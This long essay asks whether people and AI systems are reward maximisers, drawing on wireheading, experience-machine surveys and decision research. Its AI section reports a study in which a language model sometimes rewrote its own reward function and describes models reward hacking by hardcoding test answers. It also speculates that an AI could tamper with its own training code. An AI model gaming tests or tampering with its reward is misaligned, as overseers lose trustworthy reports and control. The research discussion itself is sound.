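Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward. People don't clearly fit or fail this definition. Turner guesses that most people, offered either pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He doubts that pleasure is the same thing as a reward prediction error, so he isn't quite saying that people are reward optimizers, but his guess does suggest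 that they want more from a pizza than to have eaten it.

One objection is that reward is present every time the learner learns something, while friends and pizza come and go, so credit should eventually settle on reward. Turner replies that nobody expects a robot rewarded for putting away trash in a blue room to end up caring about blue walls, so there is no more reason to expect it to care about reward. But this reply only works while the robot stays in the blue room, since the reward signal would stay the same over a varied life even as the walls changed colour. Turner partly concedes this, saying that a broad range of tasks might all strengthen thoughts about reward, though he adds that they would strengthen an interest in the tasks themselves just as much.

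Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner ends up maximising reward. One such result is for value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Suppose a drug on the other side of town, ten steps away, would give the dieter a reward of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, going to get the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 349, while the can in her hand is worth 10. After enough rounds of value iteration, she would set off across town, even if she had never tried the drug. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm covers every state. Nobody learns that way, and Turner points out that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon die.

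In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust how a program tends to act without giving it a separate model of the world to plan with. Because people plan, this is a large concession if the claim is meant to explain them.

### Weak and strong drives

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems that would learn as brains do, divides a learner into two parts. One is an agent with desires, which plans using a detailed model of the world. The other is a crude updating rule, which edits those desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected. The rule contains no understanding of the world, and might simply raise or lower the appeal of whatever the agent has in mind at the time.

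An agent like this can come to desire anything it can think about, including its own reward signal. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, a desire for more reward, other things equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, a desire for more reward and nothing else. He suggests that almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. People like to feel good, but the updating rule has also led them to desire food, friendship and much else.

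Byrnes's best explanation for why the reward signal doesn't get more of the credit is that people learn about it too late. A child learns that sweets predict a reward. Years later she reads that sweets work through signals in her brain. By then the sweets predict the reward almost perfectly, so hardly any prediction error remains to attach value to the signals. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and connects it with blocking. The dieter's thought of her own reward signal gains little value for the same reason as the jingle that the machine began to play after the tenth can.

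Timing may also matter. If the brain assigns credit mainly to things that come slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal is unlikely to receive much, because it comes at the same moment. Byrnes adds, more tentatively, that the brain may tend to assign credit to simple features of what a person sees, hears and tastes rather than to concepts from a neuroscience textbook.

These reasons explain why someone who has never tried an electrode doesn't crave one, but they stop applying once she has. Blocking fails under direct stimulation, as it did in Steinberg and colleagues' rats. Timing no longer helps either, because credit goes to whatever comes just before the stimulation, such as a lever press. An animal can therefore become devoted to the lever without having any desire concerning "reward". On Byrnes's account, people should be largely indifferent to wireheading until they try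 it, and vulnerable to it after that. This fits Portenoy's patient, who seems to have had no interest in stimulating herself until she found out what the dial did.

### Staying away on purpose

Many people, though, report actively wanting to avoid such things, rather than just being indifferent to them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". A learner explores by trying new actions and finding out how rewarding they are. A person who understands that smoking would change what she wants can refuse to try it, so the change never happens. The dieter does something similar if she takes the stairs to avoid walking past the machine.

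Almost anything a person wants for the future gives her a reason to go on wanting it, so she can refuse to wirehead even if she has no special horror of drugs. Byrnes imagines a man in the middle of a long and successful campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a psychedelic or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he would then stop campaigning. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who has come to care about dogs can see that she would not look after them after wireheading.

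Byrnes says the argument has exceptions. People often welcome changes in what they want and see them as part of growing up. They also lack some options that an artificial agent might have, since a person who wants to keep her desires from changing can't easily operate on her own brain.

One can describe this as a conflict between a person's foresight and a learning rule that responds only to rewards she has already experienced. The rule can't respond to an electrode she has never switched on. If she switches it on, the rule immediately changes what she will want the next time. On this view, addiction occurs when she fails to foresee this effect, tries the drug, and comes to want more of it.

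This explanation fits rats, which couldn't know what the lever would do to them, better than it fits people. Many smokers read the warning on the packet before their first cigarette and became addicted anyway. And if the usual estimates are right, most cocaine users never become addicted, even though they have experienced the drug's reward. Something after the first dose must therefore matter too, perhaps individual differences in response to harm like those seen in the shocked mice.

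Whether wireheading goes against a person's wishes also depends on which parts of the brain count as the person. If the person is the part that plans and has desires, then it is close to true by definition that she wants the things she desires, and an electrode would give her something else. If the person also includes the circuits that produce the reward signal, it is less clear that the electrode would be against her wishes. People do seem to side with their plans over their reward circuits when the two conflict, and an explanation of why they don't want to wirehead should account for that.

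### Where endorsed values come from

Turner developed his view with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. They hold that reward trains many desires, each of which becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. The vending machine activates the dieter's desire for sugar, and a conversation with her doctor activates her desire to be healthy. When she plans her week at home, her desire to be healthy is active and her desire for sugar mostly isn't, so she plans to take the stairs.

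This explains conflict between desires without adding any new mechanism, but it explains less well why the dieter disowns one of them. She thinks of the diet as hers and of the craving as something that gets in the way. Perhaps what she thinks she "really" wants is just whatever she happens to desire during quiet reflection. But people also crave things during quiet reflection, sometimes more than at any other time, and still disown the craving.

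Byrnes's explanation is that part of the human reward function responds to other people's approval, even when that approval is only imagined. If the dieter pictures her friends admiring her self-control, she immediately gets a small reward. If she pictures them watching her at the machine for the fifth day running, she gets a small negative reward. So she wants to have roughly the desires that her friends and the people she looks up to would approve of if they could read her mind. This applies even to desires she keeps private, because her reward function has access to her thoughts.

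Byrnes uses a case about compassion to illustrate how a reward function might respond to thoughts. An all-powerful being offers a man a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe. In return, the man's wife gets a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever know what he did. Most people would be appalled, and Byrnes argues that a reward function that responded only to outward events would give them no reason to be. He proposes that the brain learns what a suffering creature is like from encounters with actual people, and stops updating that model when no people are around. The model still responds to thoughts, so thinking about the aliens is unpleasant. This would explain why people do not gradually learn to be callous about victims they never meet. It is a hypothesis about circuits in the hypothalamus and elsewhere, and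 the proposal about approval is no better established.

If the approval account is right, people's objection to wireheading depends on what their friends admire. Someone whose friends all admired wireheading would come to endorse it, which seems plausible and a little alarming. The account also explains why people tolerate changes in their values better than the disarmament campaigner did. Friends tend to admire someone who has grown wiser, so the prospect of growing wiser is pleasant.

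A rival account gives reward a much smaller role. People spend years learning to predict what others say and write, much as a language model does. In the process they pick up concepts such as honesty and decency, and come to associate them strongly with words like "good". Reward closely guides a hungry person, but someone who is warm, fed and safe gets few strong signals from her basic drives. When she decides what to do on a Saturday, she often asks herself what someone like her ought to do, and her answer comes from her culture. This helps explain how people with much the same reward circuits can hold such different values, and how a book can change a reader's values in an afternoon without rewarding or punishing her.

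The cultural account does not explain motivation well. An anthropologist can learn a society's moral code well enough to predict every judgement its members make, yet feel no desire to live by it. The account needs something that turns knowledge into desire, and the imagined approval of people one cares about is a good candidate. The approval account in turn needs culture, since wanting to be thin is hardly an innate drive and a dieter would otherwise have no idea what her friends admire.

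The accounts disagree about how closely endorsed values follow the reward function. Turner and Pope hold that reward shaped the dieter's values, but that those values are not about reward. Byrnes holds that her endorsed values follow one component of her reward function quite closely, and that this component competes with the one that rewards eating sugar. If culture mostly determines which values people endorse, those values may have little to do with the reward function, except when a drive such as hunger is strong enough.

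### Agents that plan for reward

Some people doubt that reward trains desires for things other than reward. Programs that play Go or chess by looking ahead choose moves because they lead to positions with a high estimated chance of winning. Their reward function scores winning, so it is hard to say that reward is not their target.

A simple training method can also produce an agent that pursues reward, even if the method involves no planning. A small neural network that repeatedly chooses between two levers, where only the left one gives reward, will learn to choose left. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network will keep choosing left forever, because it learned an action rather than to pursue reward. A second network is trained by the same method, but it has a running record of its rewards, and the rewarded lever switches from time to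 time. This network learns to try the other lever after a few failures, and it continues to do so after training stops. People resemble the second network at least some of the time. Someone who hears that the vending machine has moved upstairs goes upstairs without first checking the old spot.

This shows that Turner's thesis can't be a general law about reward learning, but it doesn't settle what such an agent's goal is. In the lever world, getting the reward and choosing the rewarded lever are the same thing, so the network's behaviour can't reveal which of them is its goal. Finding out would require offering it reward without the lever, just as an electrode offers a person reward without the activity that normally produces it.

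A version of the objection also applies to people, who may be trying to maximise future reward and doing it badly. A woman considering wireheading might find the image of her family's grief so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs decades of pleasure she can picture only vaguely. If so, a cleverer person with a better imagination would accept the electrode. Turner's explanation implies the opposite, because a cleverer person would see more clearly what she would lose.

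Other critics doubt that people are good evidence about reward learning. The fear of death doesn't look much like the result of trial and error with reward, since no one learns it by dying, and neither does the wish for one's children to do well. If evolution supplied these desires in some other way, then people might refuse to wirehead because of them, and a system that learned from reward alone would lack that protection. A defender can answer that evolution often works through the reward function. For instance, it made heights frightening and left each person to learn which ladders to avoid. The defender can add that the brain's other machinery doesn't matter much, since a program that learns from reward also contains plenty of code that does something else. But the objection still weakens the inference from people to machines. One reason to take it seriously is that Greenstreet and colleagues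 found that mice formed habits with the help of a dopamine signal unrelated to reward.

### Nozick's experience machine

All these explanations assume that people don't want to wirehead. The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from surveys about an imaginary machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, and once inside she doesn't know that it isn't real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, and that their refusal showed they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Philosophers came to treat this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

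Most people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers put the scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a shorter version, and 71 per cent of their participants preferred reality, according to *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

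People who refused the machine often gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out. The encyclopedia reports that about a third of the students who turned down Weijers's machine rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. When Guido Löhr tried several versions on philosophers in 2018, one declined because "Gf would be sad", although Nozick had asked readers to set aside their duties to others. Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality made this kind of mistake, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who did.

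A more serious doubt concerns *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. A person who declines the machine might value reality, or might just dislike upheaval. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one could tell the difference by asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it, and Felipe De Brigard ran the experiment in 2010. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of his scenario, a man tells you that there has been a mix-up and your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

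De Brigard told different groups of 24 students different things about the life that awaited them outside the machine. He told one group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and only 3 of the 24 wanted to leave. The encyclopedia presents this 13 per cent as the result for the reversed question in general, which is misleading, because a person can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison and still care a good deal about reality. He told another group only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay, which is better evidence for status quo bias. De Brigard still defends that explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

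Basil Smith objected in 2011 that the samples were small, and that leaving the machine would mean losing every relationship people had. His own survey, which covered two countries and a wider mix of people, put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. If people answer this way because they fear losing everyone they know, their answers reflect a reasonable attachment to particular people as well as any irrational dislike of change.

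Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried to measure how much each factor contributes. He asked one group of students whether they would choose the machine for themselves, in a version of the scenario without irrelevant details. He asked a second group what a stranger should do, and a third about a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, so that neither choice was the status quo. In the third group, 55 per cent favoured the machine. Of the total shift of about 40 percentage points towards the machine, Weijers attributes 16 to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Status quo bias in the strict sense therefore accounts for less than a third of the shift. The split is rough, because advising a stranger may already remove some of the bias, and people might be more careless with a stranger's life than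 with their own.

Weijers also reported two new surveys of American adults. When he offered 140 people a permanent place in a machine of their own and asked what would be best for them, 42 per cent thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines and were out of reach for good, and 68 per cent of them would accept. The machine was the same in both surveys, but people in the second could no longer stay with their family and friends by refusing it.

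| The offer | Chose the machine or the pill |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | 16% |
| A shorter version of it | 29% |
| A pill that gives pleasure | 53% |
| A machine, for a stranger who has spent half his time in one | 55% |
| A machine, for oneself (2018) | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have gone into theirs | 68% |
| Staying in the machine, with prison outside | 88% |

The pill comes from *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), which tested how people respond to a less artificial and less disruptive offer. About half of the respondents said they would take it. According to the encyclopedia, the pill isn't comparable with the machine, because someone who takes it still sees the world as it is and merely feels better about it than she has reason to. This is a fair criticism of the paper's argument about Nozick, but it also makes the pill more relevant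 to wireheading than the machine is. Like the pill, an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle changes how things feel without giving anyone a false experience, such as that of writing a great poem.

They might have answered differently if the pill had come with an ulcerated finger and a neglected family. People surely object to Portenoy's patient losing everything else more than they object to her pleasure. Byrnes's distinction between weak and strong wireheading drives would predict this. Someone with a strong drive would accept every offer in the table, and most people decline at least some of them. Someone with a weak drive would accept when she would lose little that she cares about, and people become much more willing when they have less to lose. The same numbers also give some support to the idea that people are simply poor maximisers of reward, since removing the grieving family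 removes the most vivid drawback. The numbers can't distinguish between these explanations, because the family is both a vivid source of unpleasant thoughts and something that people care about.

There is also evidence that people value reality for its own sake. In 2017 Richard Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives, one of them spent in a machine, and over 90 per cent said that a stranger should choose the real one. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, so even a very slight preference could have produced the result.

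None of these respondents had ever been in a machine, so their answers reflect values that the experience has not changed. Byrnes's account implies that a week inside might change those values a lot.

### What the human case suggests about AI

Turner drew an optimistic lesson from people. If reward shapes an agent's desires without becoming what it wants, then AI systems trained by reward are unlikely to wirehead, unless something specific strengthens their thoughts about getting reward. Turner therefore argued that developers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe for a powerful agent to maximise, because they won't get an agent that maximises it. They should think of reward as a schedule for strengthening the right habits of thought. Pope has been similarly hopeful that training can instil decent values.

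Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, point out that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who care about many other things. They conclude that AI developers won't get the goals they train for either, and that a far more capable system with goals nobody chose would be a catastrophe. Turner also uses the evolutionary example, as proof that selecting for something needn't produce an agent that wants it. Both sides therefore agree that a trained agent may well not want what its reward function rewards, but they disagree about whether anyone can steer what it wants instead.

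Evidence from humans gives some support to each side. Most children grow up to care about their friends and families, even with very different upbringings, so the values that reward produces aren't random. But parents know this from long experience with children. Nobody predicted it from a description of the human reward function, and nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI system. The implications for AI also depend on where endorsed values come from, which is disputed. If decency depends on a reward for imagined approval, as Byrnes believes, then an AI system trained by reward would lack it unless someone found out how to build it in.

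Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, that a learner acquires other values before it knows anything about reward. This is true of children, but a language model reads about reward functions and reward-seeking AI systems in its pretraining text. When reinforcement learning begins, the concept is already available for credit assignment to strengthen. This also weakens Byrnes's "finders keepers" argument, which relies on the idea of reward being learned later than other values. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

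The evidence so far is limited. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly blatant ways, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under one per cent of trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, since the model had a clear opportunity and almost never took it. But the model did sometimes rewrite its reward function, even though nobody had trained it to do that specifically.

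Language models much more often find unintended ways to score well, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of doing the work. People call this "reward hacking", which sounds like wireheading, but the model cheats on the task without tampering with the reward signal. It might cheat because it wants reward, or because training strengthened the habit of making tests pass. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" in its reasoning might be repeating a phrase from its training data. To test which explanation is right, researchers could adapt the experiment Turner proposed for the pizza, offering the model a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward in many different settings, and seeing which it reliably picks.

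An AI system might also find it easier than a person to act on whatever it wants. Byrnes points out that brain surgery is much harder than changing a program. A system with access to its own training code could trigger its reward signal, or it could switch off the process that updates its desires and keep the ones it has.

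## Do people choose what they will find rewarding?

Someone who turns down an electrode that would stimulate her brain's reward system may still be trying to get as much reward as she can from ordinary life. If so, she should at least choose the things that feel best once she has them.

To test this, researchers had to separate two meanings of "utility". In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) define *decision utility* as the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, inferred from her choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use that toaster as the other. The toasters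 have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

Decision utility is roughly the value function as it shows up in choices, and experienced utility is close to liking. In the experiments below, the experimenters asked people how they felt and used the answers as a stand-in for a reward signal, which nobody recorded. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that reported pain rises in an orderly way with the strength of a shock, and that the pattern is similar across people. They also limit their claim to cases where feelings are what matters, since someone who climbs a mountain in misery may have had other reasons for going.

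They also need a rule for how good a whole episode is. They assume that adding time that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing, that making a moment better never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. From these assumptions, they prove that an episode's value must be the sum of a score for each moment, with a better feeling never scoring lower. An extra minute of pain therefore can't improve an episode.

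### More pain and a better memory

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, each student used his other hand and went through the same 60 seconds, then 30 more while the researchers secretly warmed the water by about one degree, leaving it still painful. Each student then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 did.

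The proposed explanation is the *peak-end rule*, by which people judge a past episode by the average of its worst moment and its last. For 21 of the students, pain fell noticeably during the extra half-minute, from about 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one scores (8.5 + 4.4) / 2, or 6.45. Of these 21, 17 chose the long trial. The rule predicts no strong preference for the other 11, whose pain barely fell, and they split five to six.

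The students didn't enjoy the extra half-minute, and they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could. Seventeen of the 32 correctly said afterwards that the long trial had lasted longer. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." In related experiments, people who compared two such records of pain side by side almost always picked the shorter one. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, which seems right because people rarely make it when they can compare the options directly.

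A temporal difference learner would eventually avoid the long trial, because the extra pain lowers the total it is learning to predict. But value spreads back to the start of an episode only gradually, and each student went through each trial once, so the experiment could not show whether practice would correct the preference. Charles Schreiber and Kahneman ran a better test with unpleasant noises, such as ten seconds of a loud sound compared with the same ten seconds followed by four quieter seconds. People preferred to repeat the longer noise, and the preference did not fade over ten decisions.

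In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. These patients found the final minutes less painful than the others did (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 per cent came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

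The hospital trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will choose more pain over less. The extension added only about a minute on average, and the patients who got it happened to have slightly less pain before it. Total pain was therefore almost the same in both groups, with average pain multiplied by average length at about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the extended one.

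The peak-end rule has held up. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's later judgements. The plain average of all the moments did about as well, so the peak and the end may matter less than the rule suggests. The length of the episode had essentially no effect, so the safest conclusion is that people average over an episode when they should add up its moments.

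The rule also has limits. In three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, Mah and Bernstein failed to find it for small gifts. Under the rule, adding a lesser gift to a good one should have made people less satisfied, but it did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes evidence that peaks and ends predict judgements less well after three to seven weeks. It also cites surveys in which people's ratings of a whole day followed the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted. This is not an error, because days are equally long, so ranking them by average feeling gives the same order as ranking them by total.

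Kahneman and colleagues note that the fear rats show after repeated electric shocks depends on how strong the shocks were, not on how long they lasted. Memory may ignore duration because natural selection favours survival over a pleasant life, and for an animal deciding whether to go back somewhere, the worst moment may be the most useful thing to remember. On this view, a memory can help people survive while misleading them about their own feelings.

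### Guessing how it will feel

People also choose things they have never tried, so they have to predict how they will feel. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared such predictions with actual feelings for six kinds of bad news, including a break-up, an election defeat, a failed bid for tenure and a rejection by an employer. In all six studies, people predicted that bad feelings would last longer than they did. For example, students in relationships expected a break-up to leave them much less happy a couple of months later, but students who had been through one were about as happy as those still with their partners.

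The break-up study compared different people, and some of those who had split up may have been better off apart. But the other studies support the same conclusion. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the error to mental habits they call the psychological immune system. People find reasons why the job was not for them anyway, and don't foresee that they will. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) add a second cause, *focalism*. A football fan imagining how she will feel after a big win thinks only about the game, and forgets that she will also have deadlines at work.

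Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, argue that such results may arise because people misunderstand the question. A voter asked how she will feel if her candidate loses may answer with how she will feel *about the loss*. The experimenter later asks how she feels in general, without mentioning the election, and counts the difference as an error. In their own experiments, people predicted the intensity of their feelings about an election quite accurately.

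If they are right, earlier experiments exaggerated how badly people know themselves. But people could still choose badly. A woman buying a car might predict perfectly how she will feel when she thinks about it, and still pay too much given how seldom she will think about it.

The same error may explain part of *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues asked people to predict how winning or losing money in a gamble would feel, then had them gamble. Losing hurt less than they had expected. Someone who turns down a favourable bet because she dreads losing may therefore be giving up money to avoid a loss that would hurt less than she expects.

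People find it hard to predict how much they will enjoy even familiar pleasures. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants ate the same ice cream or yoghurt, or listened to the same music, every day for a week. The participants could not predict how their liking for it would change.

### Putting things off

In the examples so far, people chose badly because they mispredicted how something would feel. People can also know exactly how something will feel, make a sensible plan, and then abandon it when it is time to act.

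Ordinary discounting doesn't cause this. Suppose the dieter has a tax return to fill in, which will cause her 10 units of misery if she does it on Monday or 12 on Tuesday, and she multiplies future misery by 0.8 for each day of delay. On Monday she compares 10 with 9.6 and puts it off. On Sunday she would have compared 8 with 7.68 and planned to put it off. Her choice may be unwise, but it is the same on both days.

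*Present bias* adds a second factor, β, which marks down everything that isn't happening now:

worth today = r₀ + β(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ is the ordinary discount for each day of waiting. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If β is 1, it reduces to exponential discounting.

Suppose β is 0.7 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. On Sunday both days are in the future, so she compares 7 for Monday with 8.4 for Tuesday and plans to do the return on Monday. When Monday comes, doing it now counts as the full 10, while Tuesday's 12 still counts as only 8.4, so she puts it off even though she has learned nothing new about the task.

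Now suppose that Wednesday is the deadline and that the job costs 14.4 by then. On Tuesday she compares 12 with 0.7 × 14.4, which is 10.08, and puts it off again. She ends up with the highest of the three costs, though on Monday she expected 12. If she knew about her bias, she would see on Monday that she would not do the return on Tuesday, and that she was choosing between 10 now and 14.4 on Wednesday. The 14.4 counts as 10.08, which is slightly more than 10, so she would do the return on Monday. Knowing about the bias can therefore change what she does even though the bias is still there.

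The evidence for present bias is stronger with work than with money. In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious computer tasks between dates. When the first date arrived, the students could divide the tasks again, and they moved work from that day to later. The same students showed much less present bias with payments of money, perhaps because money received today can be spent later. Those who postponed more work were also more likely to accept a free offer to bind themselves to their original plan, so at least some of them seem to have regarded the delay as a failing.

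This is a reason to side with Sunday's plan, but not a conclusive one, because the formula doesn't determine whether the planner or the person who has to do the work has the correct preferences. Kahneman and colleagues would count every moment equally, because an hour of misery feels the same whichever day it falls on. Sunday's plan is right by that standard, and also by the dieter's own standard if she endorses it on reflection. But a plan can also be too harsh. If a woman resolves on Sunday to give up every pleasure until Easter and gives in on Monday, her judgment on Monday may be better.

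### When the answer depends on the question

A bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning £10 and a bet with a 30 per cent chance of winning £30 are both worth £9 on average. Many people choose the first when they can have only one, but many of the same people set a higher minimum price for selling the second. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described this *preference reversal* in 1971, using bets of this kind.

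Their explanation is that the two questions draw attention to different things. Someone naming a price starts from the sum she might win, £30, and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When she chooses, the odds matter more. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of the effect by using real money and controlling for every explanation they could think of, but they still found it.

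A change of wording can have a similar effect, known as *framing*. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose to save the 200 for certain. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble, although the programmes were the same.

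Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long criticised this kind of research, thinks such results often show people interpreting language sensibly. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation is probably recommending it, and a patient who responds to the hint is using information. Gigerenzer's general position, which he calls *ecological rationality*, is that a rule should be judged by how well it works where people use it, and that logical consistency matters only if it helps. The disease problem provides some evidence for a milder version of this complaint. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Other researchers dispute whether this explains the effect in general.

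Framing and related effects have mostly held up during psychology's replication crisis. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the gambling problems on which Kahneman and Tversky had based *prospect theory*, their account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. About 4,000 people in 19 countries took part, and nearly all of the original patterns reappeared, though some were weaker. The evidence for practical applications is weaker. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of studies of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. After correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, they found no good evidence of an effect on average, although particular nudges may still work. Wording probably has a reliable effect on answers to finely balanced questions on paper, but a much smaller effect on everyday behaviour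 than enthusiasts hoped.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time participants didn't notice the swap, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

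In a later experiment, the researchers let participants choose again between the same faces, and they became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Believing they had chosen it apparently made them prefer it, which suggests that the earlier result wasn't only due to people paying little attention to photographs of strangers.

### Three drinks and a dealer

Why should it matter if a person's preferences are inconsistent? The traditional answer is that someone could take all her money.

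Suppose the vending machine sells three drinks, which the dieter would describe like this:

| Drink | Taste | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Iced tea | 1 | 10 g |
| Lemonade | 2 | 20 g |
| Cola | 3 | 30 g |

Suppose a woman compares drinks two at a time. If they differ by one point of taste, she takes the one with less sugar. If they differ by two points, she takes the tastier one. Each of her preferences is reasonable by itself, but together they form a circle, because she prefers iced tea to lemonade, lemonade to cola, and cola to iced tea.

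Suppose a woman prefers cola to iced tea, lemonade to cola, and iced tea to lemonade. She is holding an iced tea, and a dealer offers to exchange it for a cola if she pays 10p. She agrees. He then offers her a lemonade for the cola and another 10p, and after that an iced tea for the lemonade and another 10p. She accepts both offers and ends up with the drink she began with and 30p less. If her preferences stay the same, he can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

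The argument proves that someone with circular preferences who always pays to act on them, and never looks ahead or back, will lose money for nothing, but not that real people do this. In 1969 Tversky did produce circular preferences using gambles that differed slightly in odds and prizes, but in people he had selected because they seemed prone to them. A dealer would also have to know the circle in advance, and most people would become suspicious when offered something they had already traded away. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who showed preference reversals, taking a little money from them each time, and the reversals soon faded.

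The argument also doesn't show which preference is faulty. The dieter can break the circle by changing any one of the three, for example by deciding that she likes cola less than iced tea, and each change protects her from the dealer equally well. Being safe from him doesn't make her preferences good, either. Someone who consistently prefers cola to water, and water to everything that would keep her healthy, can't lose money this way.

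### A mistake about a goal, or no goal

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure from some standard of judgement or choice. People who use the term often assume that there is something the biased person really wanted. This assumption fits the students with their hands in cold water, who had a stable goal, less pain, and made an error in pursuing it. They misjudged which trial had involved less pain, and people who see the two trials side by side choose correctly.

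The face experiment doesn't fit it nearly as well. A participant who prefers the left-hand face before the trick and the right-hand face after it may have had a faint preference that the trick overwrote. Or she may have had no preference until somebody asked, and then made up an answer that became true of her. Slovic came to think that people construct many of their preferences this way, when they have to state one, and that the method of asking partly shapes what they construct.

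One way to tell these apart is to show people their inconsistency and see how they respond. If they had a stable goal, they should recognise the mistake, and nearly all should correct it in the same direction. Someone who answered the two disease problems differently and then learns that they are identical knows she must change at least one answer, but she can't work out which from the problems themselves. She might keep the cautious answer, keep the bold one or feel torn, and whatever she decides, she may be settling the question for the first time.

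Even this test is subject to framing, because explaining the inconsistency also frames the question. An experimenter who stresses the 400 deaths will probably get different corrections from one who stresses the 200 survivors.

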